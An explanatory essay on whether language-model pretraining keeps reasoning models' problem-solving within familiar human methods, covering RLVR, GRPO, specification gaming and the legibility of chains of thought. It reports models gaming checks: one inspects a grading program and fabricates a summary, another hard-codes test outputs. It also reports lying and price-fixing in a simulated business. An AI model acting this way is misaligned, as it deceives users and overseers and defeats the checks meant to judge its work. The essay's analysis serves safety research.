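# Whether pretraining keeps AI reasoning within familiar human methods

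## How a reasoning model is made

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers first train it to imitate an enormous body of text, much of it by people, and later have it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Some researchers argue that because the model starts from human text, it keeps largely to methods people already use, and that extra thinking time makes it better at those methods without leading it to very strange ones. That would weaken the old fear that powerful AI systems will satisfy the letter of a request through some bizarre plan nobody had in mind. Whether these researchers are right depends on how far the later practice can move a model away from what it learned by imitation.

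### Pretraining

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. Over trillions of tokens, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty.

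Pretraining does not reward truth, so the model learns to predict flawed proofs in the training text as well as sound ones. The result is the base model, which continues text the way similar text usually continues. Given a maths problem, it assigns a large share of its probability to the textbook approach, a small share to an odd but valid trick, and almost none to gibberish. This distribution over possible continuations, before any reinforcement learning, is the pretraining prior.

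*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of making a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. For the larger model, building the base model took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine. The team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer machines.

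Pretraining text is not always written by humans. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models pretrained most of its models on 15 to 22 trillion tokens, and about 10 trillion tokens of its data were synthetic, meaning that other models had generated or rewritten them. Both teams also added a middle stage with the same next-token objective but more selective data, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included written-out reasoning in theirs. Such a base model has already seen many examples of step-by-step problem-solving, some of them machine-made, before anyone starts training it to reason. Comparing it with the finished model therefore does not cleanly separate the effects of human text from those of reinforcement learning.

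### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model may well follow a maths question with another maths question, since exam papers do the same. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer instead. Developers supply prompts paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The penalty is of the same kind as before. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, describes it as the token-by-token mismatch between the predicted response and the target. Because the target is one particular piece of text, the model is still learning by imitation, and a different route to the correct answer earns no credit for being correct.

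For a reasoning model, the target includes a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning largely from two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model therefore often learns the human style from other models rather than directly from people. Further fine-tuning on reasoning from a different model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse, and they took this as a sign that it had learned about as much from imitation as it was going to.

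Their next step was direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on a better and a worse response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. They then moved to reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the same order for another recent open model, but developers can choose a different one. For its largest model, the K2 Team did reinforcement learning first and finished with supervised fine-tuning to repair gaps found in testing.

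### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempt at a problem instead of copying a given response, and an automatic checker scores the result. The checker compares mathematical answers with a reference answer and runs tests on code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. RLVR uses much less data than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts, including some chat prompts for which another language model judged the responses.

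The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't constrain how the reasoning is written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that the Chinese company DeepSeek deliberately trained this way. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit a model, so they skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They rewarded correct answers and a simple format that separated the working from the answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

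Its chains of thought also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company began with a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. That made the text more readable but performance slightly worse. Unless developers add a language reward like this one, the reward does nothing to keep a chain of thought looking human, and any resemblance comes from the human text that training started with.

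The most common algorithm for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO does without it and compares attempts with one another:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The checker scores each attempt.
3. Each attempt receives an "advantage": its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
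4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose also that three of the correct attempts, but only two of the twelve wrong ones, begin by substituting a new variable. The advantages of the attempts with that opening add up to 3 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +4. Training therefore makes the model more likely to begin that way, although nobody labeled substitution as a good idea. The same happens with any step that is more common among the correct attempts than among the wrong ones.

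One limitation of this method is that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolution Reasoner*). A pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step, and only repetition over many attempts separates the two. A more important limitation here is that the model learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, because every score then equals the average and every advantage is zero. The K2 and Olmo teams both discard such groups. RLVR can therefore reinforce a method only after it, or some part of it, has turned up in the model's own attempts.

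### How often a method turns up, and how far a model moves

Researchers measure a model's reach over repeated tries with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a method succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000 tries. The chance is only about 1.6% in a single GRPO group of 16, and about 12% in a group of 128, the largest the K2 Team used.

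However, a training run contains many groups of attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If a method had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any attempt, it would appear thousands of times in such a run, and training could start reinforcing it early. If the chance were one in a billion, the method would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing even once, assuming nothing else in training made it more likely.

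A rise in average accuracy can mean that a model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, or that it now solves problems it used to fail on every attempt. Pass@k helps to distinguish the two. When the K2 Team trained a version of its largest model on office tasks, pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. The team concluded that most of the gain was greater reliability, but the share of tasks the model failed on all 32 attempts also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%.

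Pass@k can be misleading. A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and a larger k gives it more chances to do so, so Yue and colleagues read a sample of the solutions by hand. They also note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Pass@k is informative only when k is a number of attempts that someone could actually run. Averaging over many problems can also mislead. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its pass@1 is 50%, and its score stays at 50% however many more attempts it gets.

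Researchers measure how much training has changed a model overall with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. They sample outputs from the trained model, divide each output's new probability by its old one, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the trained model always writes one particular solution that the original model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing, the result is about 6.9.

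Developers can also use KL divergence to keep a model close to a reference model, by subtracting a multiple of it from the training objective. DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero, but with a small coefficient of 0.001, and it replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty came to hold the model near a recent version of itself rather than the original. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the term, describing its removal as common practice, and found that training stayed stable. The K2 Team also left it out. Without it, no term in the objective pulls the model back towards its starting point, but theory and experiments are needed to determine how far the model actually moves.

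### When the score and the purpose come apart

A checker stands in for what the developer wants, and the two can differ. Behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" is usually called specification gaming, a name given to it in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). For example, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of small tasks, including summarising an article, but left the article's file empty. The grading program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, looked at the grading program and made up a summary, which passed.

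An invented summary is a kind of cheating that people easily recognise. The older worry is about solutions that would hardly occur to a person. In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argued that for most goals one might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at a "weird extreme" of the possibilities. A search for the maximum doesn't take into account anything the score leaves out, so if pushing some unmentioned quantity to an absurd value raises the score even slightly, the top-scoring plan will push it there.

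Yudkowsky's article illustrates this with a machine told to fill a cauldron. Its designer imagines it pouring in four buckets of water, but if its score rises with the amount of water, the best plan is to flood the workshop. Banning the machine from moving more than 50 kilograms does not solve the problem, because it can build helpers to do the carrying. Awarding 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else also fails, because the machine can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by having helpers refill the cauldron repeatedly in case something goes wrong. This last variant is the closest to RLVR, where the reward is also typically 1 or 0 and training also raises the probability of a 1.

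Yudkowsky proposed edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced systems and expected much milder problems from weaker ones. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about training algorithms: given a slightly faulty objective, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would stay closer to it. Both arguments depend on how strong and broad the search is. An ideal maximiser would choose the flooded workshop however strange the plan was. But a language model in RLVR has to write that plan, or something partway towards it, before the reward can reinforce it, and its first attempts come from the pretraining prior.

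## The argument in four premises

Defenders of the argument accept that RLVR rewards whatever scores well. They deny that a model with longer to think is therefore searching widely for whatever scores highest. Their case has four premises:

1. Chains of thought copy human problem-solving.
2. Longer chains refine one method more than they search many.
3. Reinforcement learning mostly reweights, meaning that it makes some of the methods a model already has more likely and others less likely, without adding any.
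4. Unintended strategies, meaning plans that satisfy the wording or scoring of a task but not its purpose, are unfamiliar ones.

A familiar method is one that is common in human text about the kind of problem at hand.

### What each premise contributes

The premise about copying concerns the methods a model starts with. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) gives the strongest version, that a chain of thought is constrained imitation and so the reasoning examples in the training data limit what it can achieve. On this view, a model adds three-digit numbers by reproducing the carrying steps it has seen, and would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically different system of symbols. Most defenders need only the weaker claim that the model assigns nearly all of its probability to human methods. Without at least that claim, the other premises give little reason to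 expect familiar reasoning, because if pretraining had already filled a model with strange methods, longer thinking would refine a strange method and reinforcement learning could promote one.

The premise about refinement covers what happens when someone uses the model. Suppose a strange plan turns up once in every 1,000 approaches a model considers. A chain of thought that picks one approach and only checks that one has a 0.1% chance of including the plan, while a chain that tries 200 independent approaches has an 18% chance. If the strange plan would score best and the model can tell, it will choose that plan whenever it appears. A model with entirely human habits could therefore carry out a wide search, given enough time and a tendency to keep trying new approaches.

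Human text shapes the base model, but people use the model that comes out of reinforcement learning, so the argument also needs the premise about reweighting. If reinforcement learning regularly added new methods, we could infer little about a model's current behavior from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual version of the premise, which is that reinforcement learning can "expose" or "amplify" habits such as self-reflection if the base model already has them to some extent. In one experiment, it failed to produce these habits in a base model whose training had not included them.

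Training that only reweights existing methods can still change a model's behavior a lot. For example, it can make a plan that had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing nearly certain. The premise excludes only plans outside the model's effective support, which is the set of outputs it produces often enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. The defender therefore has to show that dangerous plans are too rare to appear in that many samples.

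The first three premises are enough for the conclusion about search, and the fourth connects that conclusion to safety. People cheat and write about cheating, so some unintended strategies are probably common in the training text. A model can find those without searching widely.

### Who makes the argument

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of a future kind of AI modelled on the brain, defends the premises about copying and reweighting. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he notes that an AI choosing actions at random would never build a successful company or invent a new science. He thinks there are only two ways, in practice, for an AI to find the right actions. It can search for actions that bring about some goal, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms traditionally do, or it can predict what a skilled human would do and then do that.

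Byrnes expects the search to be ruthless by default, because it selects whatever works. For example, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying. Imitation avoids this problem because the people it copies are mostly not ruthless. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation.

Byrnes defended that last claim at more length later in 2026. He accepts that reinforcement learning matters, and that companies pay for it because it works. But he thinks pretraining supplies the moves, such as pressing on, backtracking or questioning an assumption, and reinforcement learning teaches the model when to use each one. He also estimates that pretraining contributes far more information to the finished model than reinforcement learning does, and he takes the readability of chains of thought as further evidence for his view.

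Byrnes thinks humanlike behaviour can still be bad. His example is Sydney, the erratic character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. He says Sydney came from imitation alone and misbehaved in a recognisably human way.

He also does not expect imitation to keep protecting anyone. He warns that the more reinforcement learning developers do, the more they dilute whatever decency a model picked up from human text, and he does not know how fast this happens. If, as he believes, reinforcement learning has contributed only a small part of today's models, and they already cheat in ways typical of it, then using much more of it is a bad prospect.

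In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years and asks whether they would develop new sciences, as humans did. He thinks today's models could not. To do so, models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that the decision would have to depend on whether the ideas achieved results. Over the centuries, that selection would gradually replace the influence of pretraining. The four premises would then describe a temporary stage in AI development, which is roughly what he believes.

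Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, draws a narrower conclusion from similar premises. Speaking for himself in an interview recorded in December 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that models are "born speaking English". In his view, pretraining makes them very good at reasoning, but only at the kind people do when they write things down. Reinforcement learning would have to do far more than it does now to replace this with a language humans could not follow. Shah therefore expects people to be able to read models' reasoning for some time yet, with a median guess of four or five years. He added that no theorem guarantees this and that he expects it to end.

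Byrnes quotes Shah with approval, but Byrnes infers the importance of imitation from readable reasoning, while Shah infers readable reasoning from the importance of imitation. Anyone who relied on both inferences without other support for either would be arguing in a circle. Shah does offer other support, citing a study by Neel Nanda and others, apparently *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning steps it can already perform.

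Anthropic reasons similarly about a model's character in its *persona selection model*. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and on this account later training selects and adjusts one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic infers that dangerous behaviour should arise from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as some human managers have done.

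This account supports the argument less than it first appears to, because it concerns motives, and a character with ordinary ambitions could pursue them through a plan nobody has thought of. Anthropic makes a related distinction between the Assistant's intentions, which the account predicts will be human-like, and their execution, which depends on the underlying model's abilities. The company also treats it as an open question how much of a model's behaviour the account explains.

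### Objections

A reader who replied to Byrnes doubted that staying close to human text is very reassuring, because human text includes the notebooks of sociopaths, documents in invented languages such as Lojban, proofs far more brilliant than the average, and stories whose writers tried hard to make their aliens strange. The reader could not say what would come out if training combined and exaggerated such material to increase reward. A defender can answer that most of this material is rare and so has little probability in the base model. But that answer depends on how rare it is and on whether reinforcement learning can build on fragments of it.

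The same reader objected to measuring reinforcement learning by how much information it adds. The amount does seem small. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of thought yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, since a model may write that much before its answer is marked right or wrong. But the reader pointed out that a complete reinforcement learning program fits into about 500 lines of code, so a general ability to learn or reason may not take much information to specify. Changing a model's goals could matter far more than teaching it a million trivial facts.

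Byrnes largely agreed, but replied that pretraining shapes goals too. A base model may well continue "I'm cold" by having the speaker put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, that continuation becomes an action with a purpose. This is a fair reply to the view that pretraining supplies only facts, but it does not show that a small later change to those goals would be harmless.

Another reader questioned whether imitation is confining at all, since humans invented writing and a perfect imitator of humans would eventually invent things like it too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone who knows no category theory, and can imitate the same person after a month of studying it, but cannot imitate the learning that happens in between. If he is right, the limit comes from language models' failure to imitate how people learn.

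*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues against the premise about reweighting. In its example, a model has learned to predict three people: rude Larry, polite Bob, and Alice, who is clever and honest. Fine-tuning on good examples makes the model write more like Alice. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that scores well, even if none of the three would ever use it. Weak reinforcement learning might still look like a choice among the three, but the essay argues that strong reinforcement learning would not, and it doesn't specify where the change happens. Its main evidence is that chains of thought can become harder to read under heavy reinforcement learning. This is the reverse of Shah's consideration and has the same weakness, because a model can express a familiar idea in garbled text or a very strange one in perfect English.

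### Three meanings of "within the prior"

Both sides often discuss whether a model stays within its pretraining prior, and they can mean quite different things by it:

- **Familiar wording:** the text reads like ordinary human language or notation.
- **Familiar steps:** each step is of a common kind, such as checking a special case or applying a known theorem.
- **Familiar method:** the whole route from the problem to the solution is one that people commonly take.

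Four cases show how these come apart.

| Case | Wording | Steps | Whole method | Serves the task's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook proof by induction | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Yes |
| Proof that joins two distant fields with known tools | Familiar | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Yes |
| Go move no expert would play | Familiar | Depends on the description | Unfamiliar | Yes |
| Program that hard-codes the expected test outputs | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | No |

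The standard proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² checks that 1 = 1², then shows that if the first k odd numbers add up to k², adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives (k + 1)². Many textbooks contain this proof, so a model that writes it out is within the prior by any definition.

A proof that joins distant fields is harder to classify. In 1978 László Lovász proved Kneser's conjecture, which concerns ways of sorting finite sets into groups, with a theorem about continuous maps on spheres. The theorem was well known, but this use of it was new. Training text from before 1978 would include the theorem but not Lovász's method. A model trained today probably has his proof in its training text, so whether a method is familiar depends on when developers collected the text.

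One reader replied to Byrnes that much mathematical discovery is like this, with a small new idea rearranging existing concepts. Byrnes agreed for small advances but doubted that this covers the two centuries of work that led from early number theory to the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. They disagreed partly about how much rearrangement it takes before a method counts as new.

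The notation for the Go move doesn't show whether it was brilliant or terrible, because players record every move as a point on the board. The step is familiar if described as placing a stone, but unfamiliar if described as placing a stone at that particular point. The idea behind the move is certainly unfamiliar, but its purpose is to win the game, which is what the programmers wanted.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours, raised a problem of this kind about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Humans grading its moves one by one would have marked down the best of its surprising moves. Shah agreed that a creative insight and a creative way of cheating the score look much the same to an observer. Strangeness alone is therefore poor evidence that a strategy is unintended.

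The hard-coded program has the opposite combination. If the task is to write a function that sorts any list, and the checker tries only three particular lists, a program can return stored answers for those three without being able to sort any others. Programming teachers know this trick well. In RLVR it would earn the same reward as a real sorting function, and finding it doesn't take a wide search. Shah described a milder example from a cybersecurity test, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro took an easier route than the one the testers intended. He said he would have done the same and would not have thought of it as cheating.

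The old worry concerns a fifth case, a plan that is both unfamiliar and unintended, like the flooded workshop in *edge instantiation*. That plan is easy to describe in plain English, and its steps are ordinary (build a helper, send it for water, repeat), but the plan as a whole is bizarre. A model could therefore arrive at it using familiar wording and steps, so the argument succeeds only if models keep to familiar methods.

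Much of the evidence that defenders offer does not show that models reason by familiar human methods. Readable chains of thought show only that the wording is familiar, though unreadable ones do not show that the method is strange. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that the reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words and then gave coherent answers.

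In the study Shah cites, Venhoff and colleagues used models' internal activity to sort the sentences in their reasoning by the kind of step each represented, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. Between 5 and 15 categories were enough for each model. They then let a base model write, and wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, they nudged the base model towards the kind of step the trained model was using. For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and trained models.

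That is good evidence that the base model already had most of the kinds of step it needed. But in this experiment the trained model still decided which kind of step to take at each of those points, and a new method could consist of such a series of decisions. With 15 kinds of step, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of 20. Nearly all of them are useless, and people have written down only a tiny fraction of the rest. Byrnes does not count a long sequence of familiar steps as a genuinely new path, so he discounts some reports that reinforcement learning has found one. That may be the right way to count for his claim about where a model's abilities come from, but it is the wrong way for the worry about strange plans, because the flooded workshop plan is also a sequence of familiar steps.

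*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which pretraining supplied the steps but not the whole methods. The researchers trained a model from scratch on an artificial task so that they could inspect each procedure it used. The pretrained model never solved the hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. The pretrained model already had the basic operations and some weak short sequences of them, and reinforcement learning assembled these into complete procedures. However, a language model trained on millions of worked solutions starts with many more complete methods than this one had.

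## Whether chains of thought copy human problem-solving

A model's chain of thought could look human because the model copied human methods, or because some problems can be solved in only a few ways. The premise that chains of thought copy human problem-solving requires the first explanation. If the resemblance came only from the problems, it would be weak evidence of how a model will approach a problem that allows stranger solutions.

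### The theoretical case

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that chains of thought copy human problem-solving because of how language models produce text. An instruction to think step by step makes text that resembles worked solutions more probable. Each step the model writes is added to its context, so the answer depends on the question and every step before it. The steps steer the model towards answers that followed similar steps in its training text. The model doesn't need to know why a step is valid to do this. Shao and Cheng compare it to a robot arm that reproduces a welder's movements without understanding metallurgy.

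They reserve the term "true reasoning" for more demanding abilities, including combining known rules in new ways, handling symbols independently of their wording, and applying principles to problems with a different structure. A model that only imitates should fail on unfamiliar structures, be sensitive to a question's wording, and make mistakes that sound plausible.

Shao and Cheng ran no experiments to test these predictions, and they label their table comparing imitation with true reasoning "hypothetical". They treat the model purely as a predictor of text and do not discuss reinforcement learning, which rewards steps for leading to correct answers, regardless of what they resemble. Their account therefore fits base models better than today's reasoning models. It also leaves open what counts as imitation. A model that joins memorised steps in an order nobody has used has copied the steps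 but not the method, and Shao and Cheng leave the question of how to distinguish such recombination from abstract reasoning to future research.

### Human and model working side by side

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) directly compared chains of thought with human problem-solving in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They begin by noting that AI has proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, yet language models have failed at simple variants of tasks such as multiplication. Shao and Cheng would expect the failures but not the proof.

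The team gave the same 30 problems to 15 reasoning models and to people recruited online. The people thought aloud as they worked, producing 1,346 transcripts. None of the problems required expertise. In one, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages, and the solver has to work out what is going on and what to do about it. GPT-4.1, another language model, then marked where each transcript showed any of 28 elements of reasoning the team had collected from cognitive science, such as checking a step, backtracking or splitting a problem into parts.

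Every element that people used also appeared in the models' reasoning. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models, and putting steps in an explicit order was 67% more common. People more often considered their circumstances (by about 22%) and their own knowledge and limits (by 7.5%). In the problem about a friend who replies slowly, one person reasoned from how the delays felt, while an Olmo model analysed the situation from outside in more than twice as many words. Both blamed a mismatch in communication styles. Part of the overall difference may come from the method, since people who think aloud tend to leave out steps they have practised.

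The two groups differed more when they failed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of people's reasoning averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. For models, the two averages differed by only 0.18. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may write locally consistent text by default, even when the reasoning behind it has gone wrong. This lends some support to Shao and Cheng's view that models learn the form of reasoning more reliably than its substance.

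The shared elements are weaker evidence of copying than they look. Largely the same elements predicted success in people and in models, and Li and colleagues recognise that any reasoner may need them to solve these problems. At least eight of the 15 models had learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, so their resemblance to people is little evidence of which human methods reinforcement learning would have preserved. Because the team drew its 28 elements from research on human thinking, the comparison could not have detected a kind of step that people never take.

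### What a model has read and what it can learn

A better test is to change a model's training data and see whether its reasoning habits change. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers applied identical reinforcement learning to two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both scored low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

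To explain the difference, they counted four habits of skilled human problem-solvers:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** choosing an intermediate target.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired result.

Qwen's base model showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama's, and more often than even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen's scores rose as it verified and backtracked in more of its attempts. Llama rarely did either at any point in training.

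Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown attempts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Attempts that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% when the chains of thought were empty or contained meaningless filler of the same length, so the benefit did not come from extra text alone.

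The researchers also changed Llama's pretraining. Verification and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. They selected documents that contained these habits, had another model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. A control version, pretrained on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits, improved little.

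This is the best evidence for the premise about copying. Llama did not develop these habits in 250 steps under the same rewards as Qwen, which suggests that Countdown itself does not force them on every solver. Longer training might have changed that, and the experiment covered only one puzzle and two small models. It also concerns only habits, which are familiar steps in the sense used earlier, and a model can check its work and backtrack like a person while pursuing a plan no person would consider.

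Reinforcement learning also changed the habits the models had copied. When Llama started with all four habits, training strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. It still checked its results but no longer explained the checks in words, as a person might.

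### What readable reasoning can show

Most chains of thought are still readable, even though RLVR does not reward readability. If reinforcement learning had fundamentally changed these models, Byrnes would expect their reasoning to look more like a string of random tokens in several languages. He grants that leading models' reasoning can be odd, but it is far closer to ordinary English than to random tokens, so he concludes that imitation still dominates.

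Developers often step in to keep chains of thought readable, which makes it harder to judge how closely they would otherwise resemble human reasoning. The best-documented early case is the language reward in *DeepSeek-R1*. When the researchers tested it on a smaller model of 7 billion parameters, the model's language stayed consistent with the reward but became steadily less consistent during training without it. A released model's readable reasoning may therefore partly reflect deliberate correction. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is only weak evidence that its reasoning was unlike a human's, though. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to a base model that had learned from both languages, and Sullivan and Koller (2026) note in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people switch languages too.

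A model could also learn a very different way of solving problems and still describe it in English, though the inference assumes that such a change would disturb its wording. RLVR doesn't penalise readable text, and if a phrasing is equally common in successful and failed attempts, GRPO doesn't consistently make it more or less likely.

One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that mathematicians and Go players, too, often reach an idea through hunches they can't put into words, then write it down in standard terms. Byrnes agreed that models might have some new ideas while their reasoning stays readable. He denied only that reinforcement learning could have totally transformed the models. His example was a teenager who spends years mastering number theory. Her later notes would baffle her younger self, even the parts in ordinary words. Models' reasoning has not changed that much, so he thinks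 the models have not either. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle the worry about strange plans, because even one could be dangerous, and a model could find it without being totally transformed.

It can also be hard to say whether a chain of thought is readable. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask people whether they can interpret the reasoning, and others have an AI judge look for meaningless text. Reasoning that makes sense sentence by sentence can still skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in.

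Another objection is that familiar words may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote out a record of a search for it in the format of A*, a standard search algorithm. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step of the record.

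The researchers trained some models on correct records of A* searches and others on records they had swapped between mazes, so that the steps were unrelated to the maze being solved. On one type of maze, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, those trained on correct records 79.9%, and those trained on swapped records 83.3%. On another type, models trained on correct records solved 56.2% and those trained on swapped records 89.1%. The swapped records helped even though the models trained on them never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given.

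Reinforcement learning did not reliably increase the share of correct solutions that had valid records. On the second type of maze, it raised the accuracy of the model with correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, but that share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first type, the share stayed at about 97 to 98%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a related result in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after fine-tuning on incorrect reasoning than on correct reasoning.

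These experiments show that reasoning text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that this is normal, because the researchers deliberately trained models on text that didn't fit the problems. Sullivan and Koller found a closer connection between the reasoning text and the answer in normally trained models. When they replaced a Qwen model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different problem, the probability of its original answer fell by about 0.9 on average. The content of the text therefore mattered, although it could still have meant something different to the model than to a human reader.

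### What the theorems on language drift prove

Language drift is the movement of a model's written reasoning away from ordinary human language during training. Sullivan and Koller provide the main evidence against the inference from readability, with three theorems about how far drift can go and a set of experiments. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response, and E is the average over prompts.

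The order of the two distributions matters. The KL divergence described earlier averages over what the trained model writes, whereas this one averages over what people write. It therefore penalises a model for leaving out things people would say, even if everything the model says is ordinary. Suppose people use two textbook methods for a problem equally often, and a model uses only these two methods. If the model uses the first 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 2.8. If it uses the second only once in a million attempts, its drift is about 6.2, and if it never uses the second, its drift is infinite.

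With this definition, Sullivan and Koller prove that:

1. Drift under RLVR has no upper limit.
2. Drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite upper limit.
3. Whatever cap someone puts on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward.

The proof for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) treats any series of models whose average reward never falls as a training run. It uses a hypothetical model that answers every problem correctly but first writes the reasoning a human would be least likely to write. Blending more and more of this model into the original one never lowers the reward, and the drift grows without limit, so the reward alone does not rule out extreme drift. But the proof does not show that training would go that way. RLVR can reinforce only what the model writes, and a base model would almost never write the least human reasoning possible.

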